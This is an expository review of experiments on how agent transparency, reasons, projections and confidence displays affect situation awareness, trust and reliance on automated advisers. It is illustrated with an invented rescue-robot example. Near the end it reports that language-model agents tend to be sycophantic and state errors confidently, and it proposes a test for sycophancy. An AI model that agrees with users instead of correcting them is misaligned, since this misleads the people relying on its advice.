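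In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of a collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display showed different amounts of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

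More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without raising their workload. Complex traffic reduced their awareness, raised their workload and made them take longer to understand the system. With a more transparent display, however, they understood the system's reasoning about as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic, which suggests that showing the reasoning helps most where people would find it hardest to work out themselves.

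However, the navigators took longer to understand what the system had decided and planned when the display also showed its reasoning. A few more seconds hardly matter on a ship that is ten minutes from a possible collision, but the invented leader has only 20 seconds for each proposal. Van de Merwe and colleagues also advise caution in time-critical work.

The participants did this job for a living, but this is one experiment with 34 people. The comprehension finding is also partly a result of the test design, since people will answer questions about a system's reasoning better when they can see that reasoning.

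### Pilots and a panel that could be hidden

The experiment by Vogl and colleagues is more recent, and its results are harder to interpret than its conclusions suggest. Twenty-four army aviators, with an average of 2,590 flight hours, did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, tracking a target and balancing fuel tanks. When a program estimated that their workload was too high, it could either take over one of these tasks automatically or suggest a handover that the pilot could refuse.

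A panel, hidden in half of the sessions, showed the estimated workload, a short forecast of it and the limits at which the automation would act. Each pilot worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations. The table gives average SAGAT scores, here converted to a scale from 0 to 100, and the pilots' SART ratings of their own understanding.

| Panel | Who decides on handovers | Perception | Comprehension | Projection | Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) |
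|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Automation | 62 | 70 | 21 | 4.46 |
| Hidden | Pilot | 51 | 85 | 36 | 4.22 |
| Shown | Automation | 66 | 57 | 72 | 4.33 |
| Shown | Pilot | 60 | 82 | 54 | 4.43 |

With the panel visible, average projection scores more than doubled, from about 29 to 63, while average comprehension scores fell from about 78 to 70. Both differences were significant. Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the panel by default and write that hiding it improved both comprehension and projection, but their averages show an improvement only in comprehension.

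The mistake seems to come from misreading a sign. The study used a statistical model to find the mix of scores that best distinguished the two displays, and the sessions with a hidden panel scored high on it. But the model gives projection a negative weight, so a high score goes with poor projection. The finding that the panel raised workload looks doubtful for a similar reason. Pilots rated their workload at about 61 out of 100 with either display. The finding rests on a multitasking measure, which the researchers had reversed so that high values mean more workload, and this measure was lower with the panel shown. Unless the table is mislabelled, the experiment is poor evidence for hiding the panel.

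The pilots' self-ratings did not differ significantly between conditions on any of the three SART scales, although their SAGAT scores for comprehension and projection did. On average, they rated their understanding lowest in the condition where their comprehension score was highest, though the differences were small enough that this may be chance. A researcher who had used only SART would have concluded that neither the panel nor the handovers affected awareness.

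### Are reasons or projections responsible?

Most of these experiments can't show whether designers with room for only one addition should display the agent's reasons or its projections. All 17 studies in the review used cumulative designs, in which each version of the display adds information to the previous one. Typically, one group sees the agent's status, the next sees status and reasons, and the last sees status, reasons and projections. Selkowitz's displays and Wright's convoy messages were also cumulative.

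Such a design never tests projections without reasons. It also confounds the kind of information with its amount, because the group with projections always gets the most information. If that group predicts the agent best, the cause may be the projections, their combination with the reasons, or the extra information. If it does badly, the projections may be useless, or people may have run out of time before reading them. The navigators' displays also differed in both the amount and the type of information, and the pilots' panel combined the automation's limits (a kind of reason) with a forecast.

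The second of Skraaning and Jamieson's nuclear experiments comes closest to isolating the effect of giving reasons. Operators rated their awareness higher when spoken messages told them what equipment had failed and why than when the messages left out the reason or there were no messages. But these were self-ratings, and the fuller messages were presumably also longer. By contrast, people watching a squad's robot were no more aware when its display added the factors underlying what it showed. So reasons can help people understand an agent, most clearly in the navigators' case, but there is little evidence that they help people predict it.

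For projections, Selkowitz's studies and the pilots' scores both point to better answers about the future. It is unclear how much of that improvement comes from understanding rather than reading an answer off a screen. Another study in the review found no benefit. Its robot told people what it saw and which way it would turn, and in one version added "in order to avoid a collision". The experimenters counted the addition as a projected outcome, although most people would call it an obvious reason for the turn. Comparisons between studies are less meaningful when researchers label the same words differently.

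*Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, 2022) avoided the cumulative design. Its 180 online participants defended cities from missiles in a simple game, with an agent that aimed for them in some sessions and was right 80% of the time. Each of six groups saw one kind of added display. Two groups saw the agent's status, two saw its reasons and two saw its projections. Self-rated awareness did not differ significantly between the groups. The only measure of awareness was a three-item SART, so this result is little evidence of what people knew.

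Performance did differ between displays. When people aimed for themselves, those who could see the order in which the agent would have attacked the missiles stopped a smaller share of the dangerous ones than they had with no display, by 9 percentage points. Those who saw the missiles' paths did 3 points better than they had with no display. The attack order counted as a projection, but so did a graph of whether the team was improving, which has almost nothing in common with a plan of attack. Daronnat and colleagues therefore compared six particular displays more than three kinds of information.

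### A design that would separate them

To separate the two, a researcher needs four versions of the message: status only, status with reasons, status with projections, and status with both. The researcher keeps the amount of information constant by adding further facts about status to the shorter versions. In the invented search, the robot might say "I am on the second floor" instead of "I heard a voice near its door". This filler can distract people, so a fifth version with only the bare status is worth including as a check. Boyer and colleagues did part of this in a spaceflight experiment that varied the type of explanation and measured awareness.

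Suppose the leader completes four missions in similar buildings, one with each message. The researcher freezes each mission six times and asks six questions each time, two at each level, one about the search and one about the robot. Each mission therefore has 36 questions, twelve per level. The table shows invented numbers of correct answers.

| Message | Perception (of 12) | Comprehension (of 12) | Projection (of 12) |
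|---|---|---|---|
| Status only | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| With reasons | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| With projections | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| With both | 8 | 9 | 9 |

The effect of reasons is the average of two differences: what they add to status alone, and what they add when projections are already there. On the projection questions,

Effect of reasons = ½ [(6 − 4) + (9 − 8)] = 1.5

Effect of projections = ½ [(8 − 4) + (9 − 6)] = 3.5

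The pattern reverses on the comprehension questions, where reasons add 3.5 correct answers and projections add 0.5. A cumulative study would have run only the first, second and fourth rows. It would have shown that reasons add two correct predictions and projections another three, but not that the leader gets eight out of twelve with projections and no reasons, one fewer than with the full message. If the leader mainly needs to know where the robot will be, the extra sentence of reasons may not be worth the time it takes to read.

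One leader's results would prove very little. If the leader has an even chance of answering each question correctly, a score out of twelve will typically vary by 1.7 through luck alone, and the difference between two scores by about 2.4, which is larger than some of the effects in the table. With 24 leaders, the average difference will typically vary by only about 0.5 through luck. The researcher also has to vary the order of the messages from one leader to the next, because leaders will know the robot better by the fourth mission.

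The easiest result to overlook is in the perception column, where the leader answered one fewer question correctly when messages included projections, with or without reasons. If the same small loss appeared across 24 leaders, the researcher would need to check whether it came from the questions about the robot or those about the four searchers. Being slightly less sure of the robot's battery would not matter. But if leaders lost track of where searchers were while learning more about the robot, the projections would belong on the map or behind a button instead of in every message.

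## Testing whether trust matches reliability

A rescue leader can know where the robot is going and why, and still depend on it too much or too little. More trust helps only people who trusted the agent too little before, but designers often test for this problem by asking people how much they trust the agent and counting a higher rating as success. The hypothetical search robot is right in 80 of 100 proposals, so greater willingness to accept them helps with those 80 and hurts with the other 20. If the robot were right in only 20, a display that doubled the leader's trust would do harm.

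### What people say and what they do

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Bhaskara describes one, adapted from a survey by Jian and colleagues, in which people rate 16 items from 1 to 7. Separate items cover four stages of the agent's work: gathering information, analysing it, suggesting decisions and carrying them out. This is useful because the leader may trust the robot's microphone but not its choice of rooms.

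Reliance is behaviour, so researchers can measure it from a log. For each proposal the agent makes, the log has to record whether the person accepted it, checked it, rejected it or took over, and whether the proposal was right. Both are needed because an acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether the person judged the proposals well or trusted them blindly.

Trust and reliance need separate measures because they don't always change by the same amount. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, cites a meta-analysis in which greater reliability raised trust about twice as much as it raised dependence on the automation. Short also cites evidence that trust predicts dependence less well when workload is high. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*,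 note that some experiments confirm that reliability affects reliance through trust, while others contradict it.

Trust ratings also vary with factors unrelated to competence. In *It's a disaster!* (2020), people rated a more humanlike agent as less competent and less trustworthy than a less humanlike one, although the two performed equally well.

In *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022) measured trust with a survey and reliance by counting how many of an agent's recommendations people accepted. Their 38 students worked in teams of two people and one agent, placing crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. When the agent communicated less, the two people also trusted each other less. The researchers recorded brain activity with light sensors on the head and found that data from the 15 seconds before a decision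 could help predict whether a person would trust the agent. Such sensors could replace some questionnaires, but they can't show whether the agent deserved the trust.

### Counting right and wrong acceptances

Suppose the invented robot makes 100 proposals, 80 of them right, and the leader has to accept or reject each one. A decision is correct if the leader accepts a right proposal or rejects a wrong one. The table compares the leader's decisions under three kinds of message with those of a leader who accepts everything.

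| Robot's messages | Right proposals accepted (of 80) | Wrong proposals accepted (of 20) | Correct decisions (of 100) | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 76 | 14 | 82 | 1.1 |
| Useful reasons | 74 | 6 | 88 | 2.0 |
| Merely persuasive reasons | 79 | 18 | 81 | 1.0 |
| Any, and the leader accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 80 | None shown |

Persuasive reasons raise acceptances from 90 to 97 and would probably raise the leader's trust rating too, but the leader makes one fewer correct decision. Useful reasons lower acceptances from 90 to 80, and the leader makes six more correct decisions. A designer who compared the three messages only by acceptances would choose the persuasive reasons, which lead to the fewest correct decisions.

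The last column gives d-prime, a measure from signal detection theory of how well a person can tell right proposals from wrong ones:

d′ = z(share of right proposals accepted) − z(share of wrong proposals accepted)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the three kinds of message:

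- No reasons: z(0.95) − z(0.70) = 1.64 − 0.52 ≈ 1.1
- Useful reasons: z(0.925) − z(0.30) = 1.44 + 0.52 ≈ 2.0
- Persuasive reasons: z(0.9875) − z(0.90) = 2.24 − 1.28 ≈ 1.0

A leader has a d-prime of 0 if they accept right and wrong proposals at the same rate. (The formula gives no value for a leader who accepts everything, because z of 100% is infinite, but that leader hasn't distinguished right proposals from wrong ones either.) D-prime is useful because it measures how well a leader tells right proposals from wrong ones, separately from how willing they are to accept proposals in general.

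It also shows why matching trust to reliability has to mean more than matching an average. With useful reasons, the leader accepts 80 proposals from a robot that is right 80 times. A leader who accepted 80 proposals at random would have the same acceptance rate, but would on average accept 64 right proposals and 16 wrong ones. Including the 4 wrong proposals rejected, that leader would make 68 correct decisions, compared with 80 from accepting everything.

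With 20 wrong proposals, one decision changes the share of wrong acceptances by five percentage points, so the difference between 1.0 and 1.1 is not meaningful. A more reliable robot would produce fewer errors to test. Experimenters therefore often use less reliable advisers than people would want at work, and people may treat a 75% reliable adviser very differently from one that is 99% reliable.

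### What reasons added, and then uncertainty

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) recorded both kinds of correct decision, accepting the agent's recommendation when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. Participants directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a second choice. Each participant completed eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, Plan A was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

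The simplest display showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, including the vehicles' speed, coverage and capabilities, in a text box and a wheel-shaped graphic. The third also showed what was uncertain, using semi-transparent graphics and sentences such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

Adding reasons to the display raised correct use of Plan A by 11 percentage points and correct rejection by 12. Adding uncertainty raised correct use by another 2 points and correct rejection by another 14. The table combines these gains with the rates that Bhaskara gives for the two fuller displays. The last two columns are approximate because they are calculated from the averages.

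| Display | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Correct decisions (of 8) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| With reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| With reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 | 2.1 |

Someone who always accepted Plan A would have been right five times in eight, and people with the simplest display did only slightly better. With the uncertainty information, people rejected more wrong plans without rejecting more right ones, so it did more than make them cautious. On these averages, people accepted about five plans in eight with every display, so a study that recorded only acceptance would have found almost no effect.

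Participants trusted the agent's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the simplest, while trust with the middle display did not differ significantly from either. Trust in the agent's analysis did not change, which Mercado and colleagues had expected because the information supporting the agent's recommendations was always accurate. Neither workload nor response time increased.

The main limit on the result is that participants had a correct account of the plan, so they could catch errors by comparing it with a message from the commander. If the hypothetical robot mistakes a dripping pipe for a voice, the reason it gives will also be wrong, and the leader may have nothing to compare it with.

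*The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues, 2020) continued this work with a base-defence task. An early report from the project, reviewed by Bhaskara, compared three displays. The first showed the agent's reasons, the second added projected success, and the third also added uncertainty. The third display listed what was uncertain and what the agent had assumed about it, for example that the length of a search for a man was uncertain and that the agent had assumed he would be found quickly. People accepted correct plans most often with the third display but rated it the least usable. The report gave no significance tests for either result. The National Academies committee cites a 2017 report by Stowers and colleagues in which uncertainty information improved performance without a corresponding rise in trust.

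These results suggest that a display can help people even when they don't like it more or trust the agent more. Stating the assumption is a good idea because a commander who knows the man is hiding can see at once that the plan is too optimistic.

### A decade of advice on vehicles

Most of the later evidence on accepting and rejecting advice comes from Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, and his collaborators. Their participants choose an uninhabited vehicle for each mission with help from an automated adviser, as in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments on letting people choose their display.

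In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), people could check the automation's advice with a calculator, but each check cost them money. A more transparent display led them to check less often and did not make their decisions more accurate. They also no longer took longer over high-risk decisions than low-risk ones. Loft and colleagues count less checking as a benefit, which is fair when accuracy stays the same and checks are expensive. Less checking would be dangerous if the display only looked complete. Raising the stakes worked better than transparency for catching errors. People checked more on high-risk missions and rejected more wrong advice, though they also reported a higher workload.

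A second experiment from 2021, led by Bhaskara, had worse results. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), greater transparency made people more biased towards the advice, less likely to reject it when it was wrong, and less able to tell right advice from wrong.

Experiments from 2023 onwards mostly found that people got better at telling right advice from wrong, mainly because they accepted more of the right advice. They also became more inclined to agree with the adviser in general. In an experiment that helps explain this, Gegoff and colleagues told participants before each block of missions whether the adviser would be 65% or 90% reliable. Transparency helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable adviser but not from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people didn't study the details closely when they expected the advice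 to be right. If so, a transparent display protects people least against the errors of a very reliable agent.

In nearly all this work, the extra information came with a recommendation, so nobody could tell which of the two had helped. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) varied the two independently. One group received no extra information, another a medium amount and another a large amount, and everyone completed some missions with a recommendation and some without. Both the information and the recommendations were sometimes wrong.

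When people had a recommendation, they decided faster and more accurately but became worse at telling whether the system's information was correct. More information significantly improved accuracy only when people also had a recommendation. This is a little surprising, because people seemed to scrutinise the information more without one. A recommendation may help by giving people a specific claim to test, so they don't have to weigh every option from the beginning.

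The invented robot might therefore do better to propose room 14 and give its reasons than to list its readings for six rooms and leave the choice to the leader. But the proposal could make the leader slower to notice that the microphone is faulty. A separate sensor check would help, since its warning wouldn't depend on how closely the leader reads the robot's reasons.

Telling people to be careful seems to help less than giving them a more transparent display. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, some participants were told to take their time and check the display whenever their trust was inappropriate. This feedback, which didn't identify where the error was, did not improve accuracy, but a more transparent display did.

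### Saying how sure the agent is

A confidence figure seems to solve that problem, since the agent marks the proposals it is least sure of. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested this with 131 students, who each completed 200 missions with an adviser that was right 75% of the time. For about half the students, every piece of advice was labelled "somewhat" or "highly" confident. Each student used both a simple and a more transparent display.

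The more transparent display improved accuracy, sped up decisions, lowered perceived workload and raised trust. The confidence label had no overall effect on any of these with either display, but the students did use it. When confidence was lower, they rejected more wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice, took longer and found the work harder.

The invented search shows why a useful label can lead to poor decisions. Suppose the robot is highly confident in 60 proposals, of which 54 are right, and somewhat confident in the other 40, of which 26 are right. A leader who accepts the first group and rejects the second makes 54 + 14 = 68 correct decisions. Accepting everything gives 80, because even the less confident proposals are right more often than not. The label is still useful for choosing which proposals to check. With time for 20 checks, the leader will find about seven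 errors among the less confident proposals, but only about four in a random sample of all 100.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots an aid for dealing with ice in flight that displayed its current confidence. These pilots were less likely to follow bad advice than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability, but many reported always disagreeing with low-confidence advice, which meant rejecting some that was right. Changing how an aid displays its confidence may not help. Bartlett and McCarley asked people whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, with help from an aid that gave its certainty as a rating, odds such as 39 to 1, or a percentage. None of these formats improved people's use of the aid. With alarms, however, people did better with three grades ("ok", "potentially too high" and "too high") than with two.

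Mercado's uncertainty statements may have worked better than confidence labels because people could see specifically what was uncertain and check it. No experiment has yet compared the two for the same agent and task, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

### Why two meta-analyses disagree

Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023) statistically combined the results of many experiments in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* and found that transparency had substantial benefits. The table gives their effect sizes as Short reports them. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 moderate and 0.8 large.

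| Effect of more transparency on | All tasks | Routine work | When the automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

The drop in errors is the most encouraging figure. The last column is less encouraging, because dependence rose most and errors fell least in the situations where people should have stopped depending on the automation. The dependence and error figures may come from different experiments, so they can't show that the rise in dependence limited the drop in errors.

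Rajabiyazdi reached a much more cautious conclusion in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (2023), a talk based on doctoral research at the University of Toronto. Of the 46 eligible experiments Rajabiyazdi found, 30 measured task performance. One analysis included ten studies that compared people who received one additional type of information with people who didn't. Rajabiyazdi writes in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* that we cannot conclude from these ten studies that transparency improves task performance on average.

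Part of the disagreement comes from what each analysis counted. Sargent and colleagues drew on 81 studies, including those that introduced transparency and those that increased it. Rajabiyazdi admitted only randomised experiments and sorted them by how many types of information they added. In Mercado's experiment, adding reasons to the plans would count as one type, while adding both reasons and uncertainty would count as two and be analysed separately. Correct rejection rose by 12 points in the first comparison and by 26 in the second, so an analysis limited to single additions can miss much of what a full display achieves. But combining all kinds of display, as Sargent and colleagues seem to have done, makes it hard to tell what caused the average benefit. The analyses also covered different outcomes. Sargent and colleagues found some of their largest effects on trust, which Rajabiyazdi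 had not yet analysed.

The rest of the disagreement is about what an average means. Rajabiyazdi used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect differs from one study to another. Suppose ten studies have an average effect of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.2, and the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5. These numbers are invented. The 95% interval for the average effect is

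0.3 ± 1.96 × 0.2, or −0.09 to 0.69.

It includes zero, so the analyst can't conclude that transparency helps on average, even though the best estimate is a benefit. The interval for the effect in one new system is much wider:

0.3 ± 2.31 × √(0.5² + 0.2²), or −0.94 to 1.54.

(The multiplier is 2.31 because there are only ten studies.) The second interval matters more to a designer, who is building one system rather than an average of ten. It runs from a large harm to a very large benefit.

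"Cannot conclude" is therefore a weaker claim than "does not work", and the two meta-analyses don't flatly contradict each other. Sargent and colleagues give good reason to expect benefits across the displays researchers have chosen to test, but Rajabiyazdi's results are good reason not to assume that a new display will help. That analysis also had not yet checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results, and correcting for it would probably lower the average benefit.

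Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment in which 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of parts in a hydraulic system with help from a model. Showing them how much weight the model gave to each factor, the rules behind its decision, or both did not demonstrably improve their performance or their reliance on the model. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

### Reasons that persuade without informing

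An explanation can raise trust without helping people judge the advice. The National Academies committee warns that explanations may make people rely too much on automation, and cites two 2019 studies in which this happened even though the explanations contained no substantive new information.

The committee uses a theory by Lee and See to explain how people come to trust an agent. They may trust it because it makes them feel safe, because it resembles something they already trust, or because they have followed its reasoning. Only the last requires a good reason. An adviser that talks like a pilot can gain some of the trust people give to pilots, regardless of what it says. The invented robot may sound more expert announcing "acoustic signature consistent with human vocalisation, sector 14" than saying "I heard a voice near room 14, but it may have come from room 15". The second message is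 much more useful for deciding whether to send anyone.

In Mercado's study, people rejected more wrong plans when they saw reasons, which is good evidence against the claim that explanations generally cause over-reliance. The reasons described the plan in terms that people could compare with what they already knew. People can't make that comparison when an explanation contains only technical language or a general assurance.

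A second reply is that accepting wrong advice can be sensible. Suppose the invented robot searches alone, so that accepting a wrong proposal wastes 2 minutes, while rejecting a right one delays finding a casualty by 10 minutes. The leader with useful reasons wrongly accepts 6 proposals and wrongly rejects 6, losing 72 minutes in total. That is more than the leader with persuasive reasons, who loses 46, or a leader who accepts everything, who loses 40.

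A leader who considered how much time each kind of error loses might accept proposals whenever in doubt. With a d-prime of 2.0 (a measure of how well the leader can tell right proposals from wrong ones), that leader could accept 79 of the right proposals and only about 12 of the wrong ones, losing 34 minutes. Over-reliance is therefore hard to diagnose from acceptances alone. A researcher also needs to know how much time is lost to each kind of error and whether the participants knew this.

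People also sometimes rely on an agent too little. Short asked 208 people in one experiment and 163 in another to decide whether a school should close because of snow, using a forecast that was 70% or 90% reliable. Greater reliability increased trust, dependence and accuracy, but people still depended too little on the highly reliable forecast. Bartlett and McCarley found the same pattern in their dot task, where people using a very reliable aid did worse than the aid would have done alone. A persuasive explanation could improve such people's decisions by accident, because it would make them rely on the agent more, at least until the agent became less reliable.

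Agents built on language models make these problems worse, because they can produce a confident, friendly reason for almost anything. In a 2026 review of this research, Mirsky and colleagues conclude that explanations do not consistently help people and AI perform better together. They report that users may rely on a model's errors when the model states them confidently, and that models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users when a correction would be more useful. They also cite long-term evidence that people who choose to use chatbots more are more dependent on them, but this evidence does not show that chatbots cause the dependence.

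These conclusions come from a review, not a new experiment. The advisers in the experiments above had fixed displays and answered one kind of question, so their acceptance rates are weak evidence of how often people would accept advice from an assistant that can discuss anything and argue back. Mirsky and colleagues recommend basing an agent's statements of confidence on evidence of its past performance on the task, and judging success by how well people delegate to the agent, check its work and intervene.

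The usual test should also check for sycophancy. Suppose the robot in the example runs on a language model and the leader says, "I think it's room 9." If the robot agrees, it may only be repeating the leader's guess. A researcher should present the same evidence twice, with the leader favouring the right room one time and a wrong room the other. If the robot agrees both times, its agreement is not evidence that the leader is right. Counting how often the leader accepts the robot's answers would miss this, because leaders will nearly always accept their own opinion when the robot repeats it.

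### Trust from a record and trust from reasons

People can also learn to trust an agent without any explanation, by watching it succeed. A 2020 experiment by Hussein and colleagues compared these two sources of trust. Its 32 participants supervised a simulated drone swarm that was either 70% or 90% reliable and either did or didn't show how it worked.

According to Eloy and colleagues, trust built mainly on reliability made people rely on the swarm more and reject fewer of its recommendations overall. Trust built on transparency was associated with more correct rejections and therefore better performance. Both kinds of trust might get the same score on a questionnaire, although they have opposite effects on how likely people are to catch an error.

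An agent's record of 80 successes in 100 applies equally to every proposal, so it can make the leader more willing to accept proposals but no better at choosing which to accept. The agent's reasons can help with that choice because they can be strong for one proposal and weak for the next. Keeping separate records, for example for offices and basements, can also help somewhat, but it can't distinguish one basement proposal from another.

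It is less clear how reliability and transparency combine to affect trust. A review by Short covers four experiments that varied both. In two of them, including Hussein's, neither changed the other's effect on trust. In Gegoff's experiment, transparency made trust depend less on the adviser's reliability, while in a 2017 experiment by Kaltenbach and Dolgov, it made trust depend more on reliability. The tasks ranged from supervising drones to making coffee, and transparency meant something different in each, which may be enough to explain the conflicting results.

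Both kinds of trust are hardest to judge after a serious failure. In *It's a disaster!*, the task suddenly became much harder halfway through, and the agent failed to help, then apologised and explained itself. Trust fell, but transparency did most to restore it at this point. Whether restoring trust is good depends on what caused the failure. If a collapsed wall blocked the hypothetical robot's microphone for ten minutes, an apology and explanation can rightly win back the leader's trust once the robot has moved. If the microphone is broken, the same response would lead the leader to accept more bad proposals. The researcher can tell whether the renewed trust is justified only by recording which of the next proposals the leader accepts and which of those are right.
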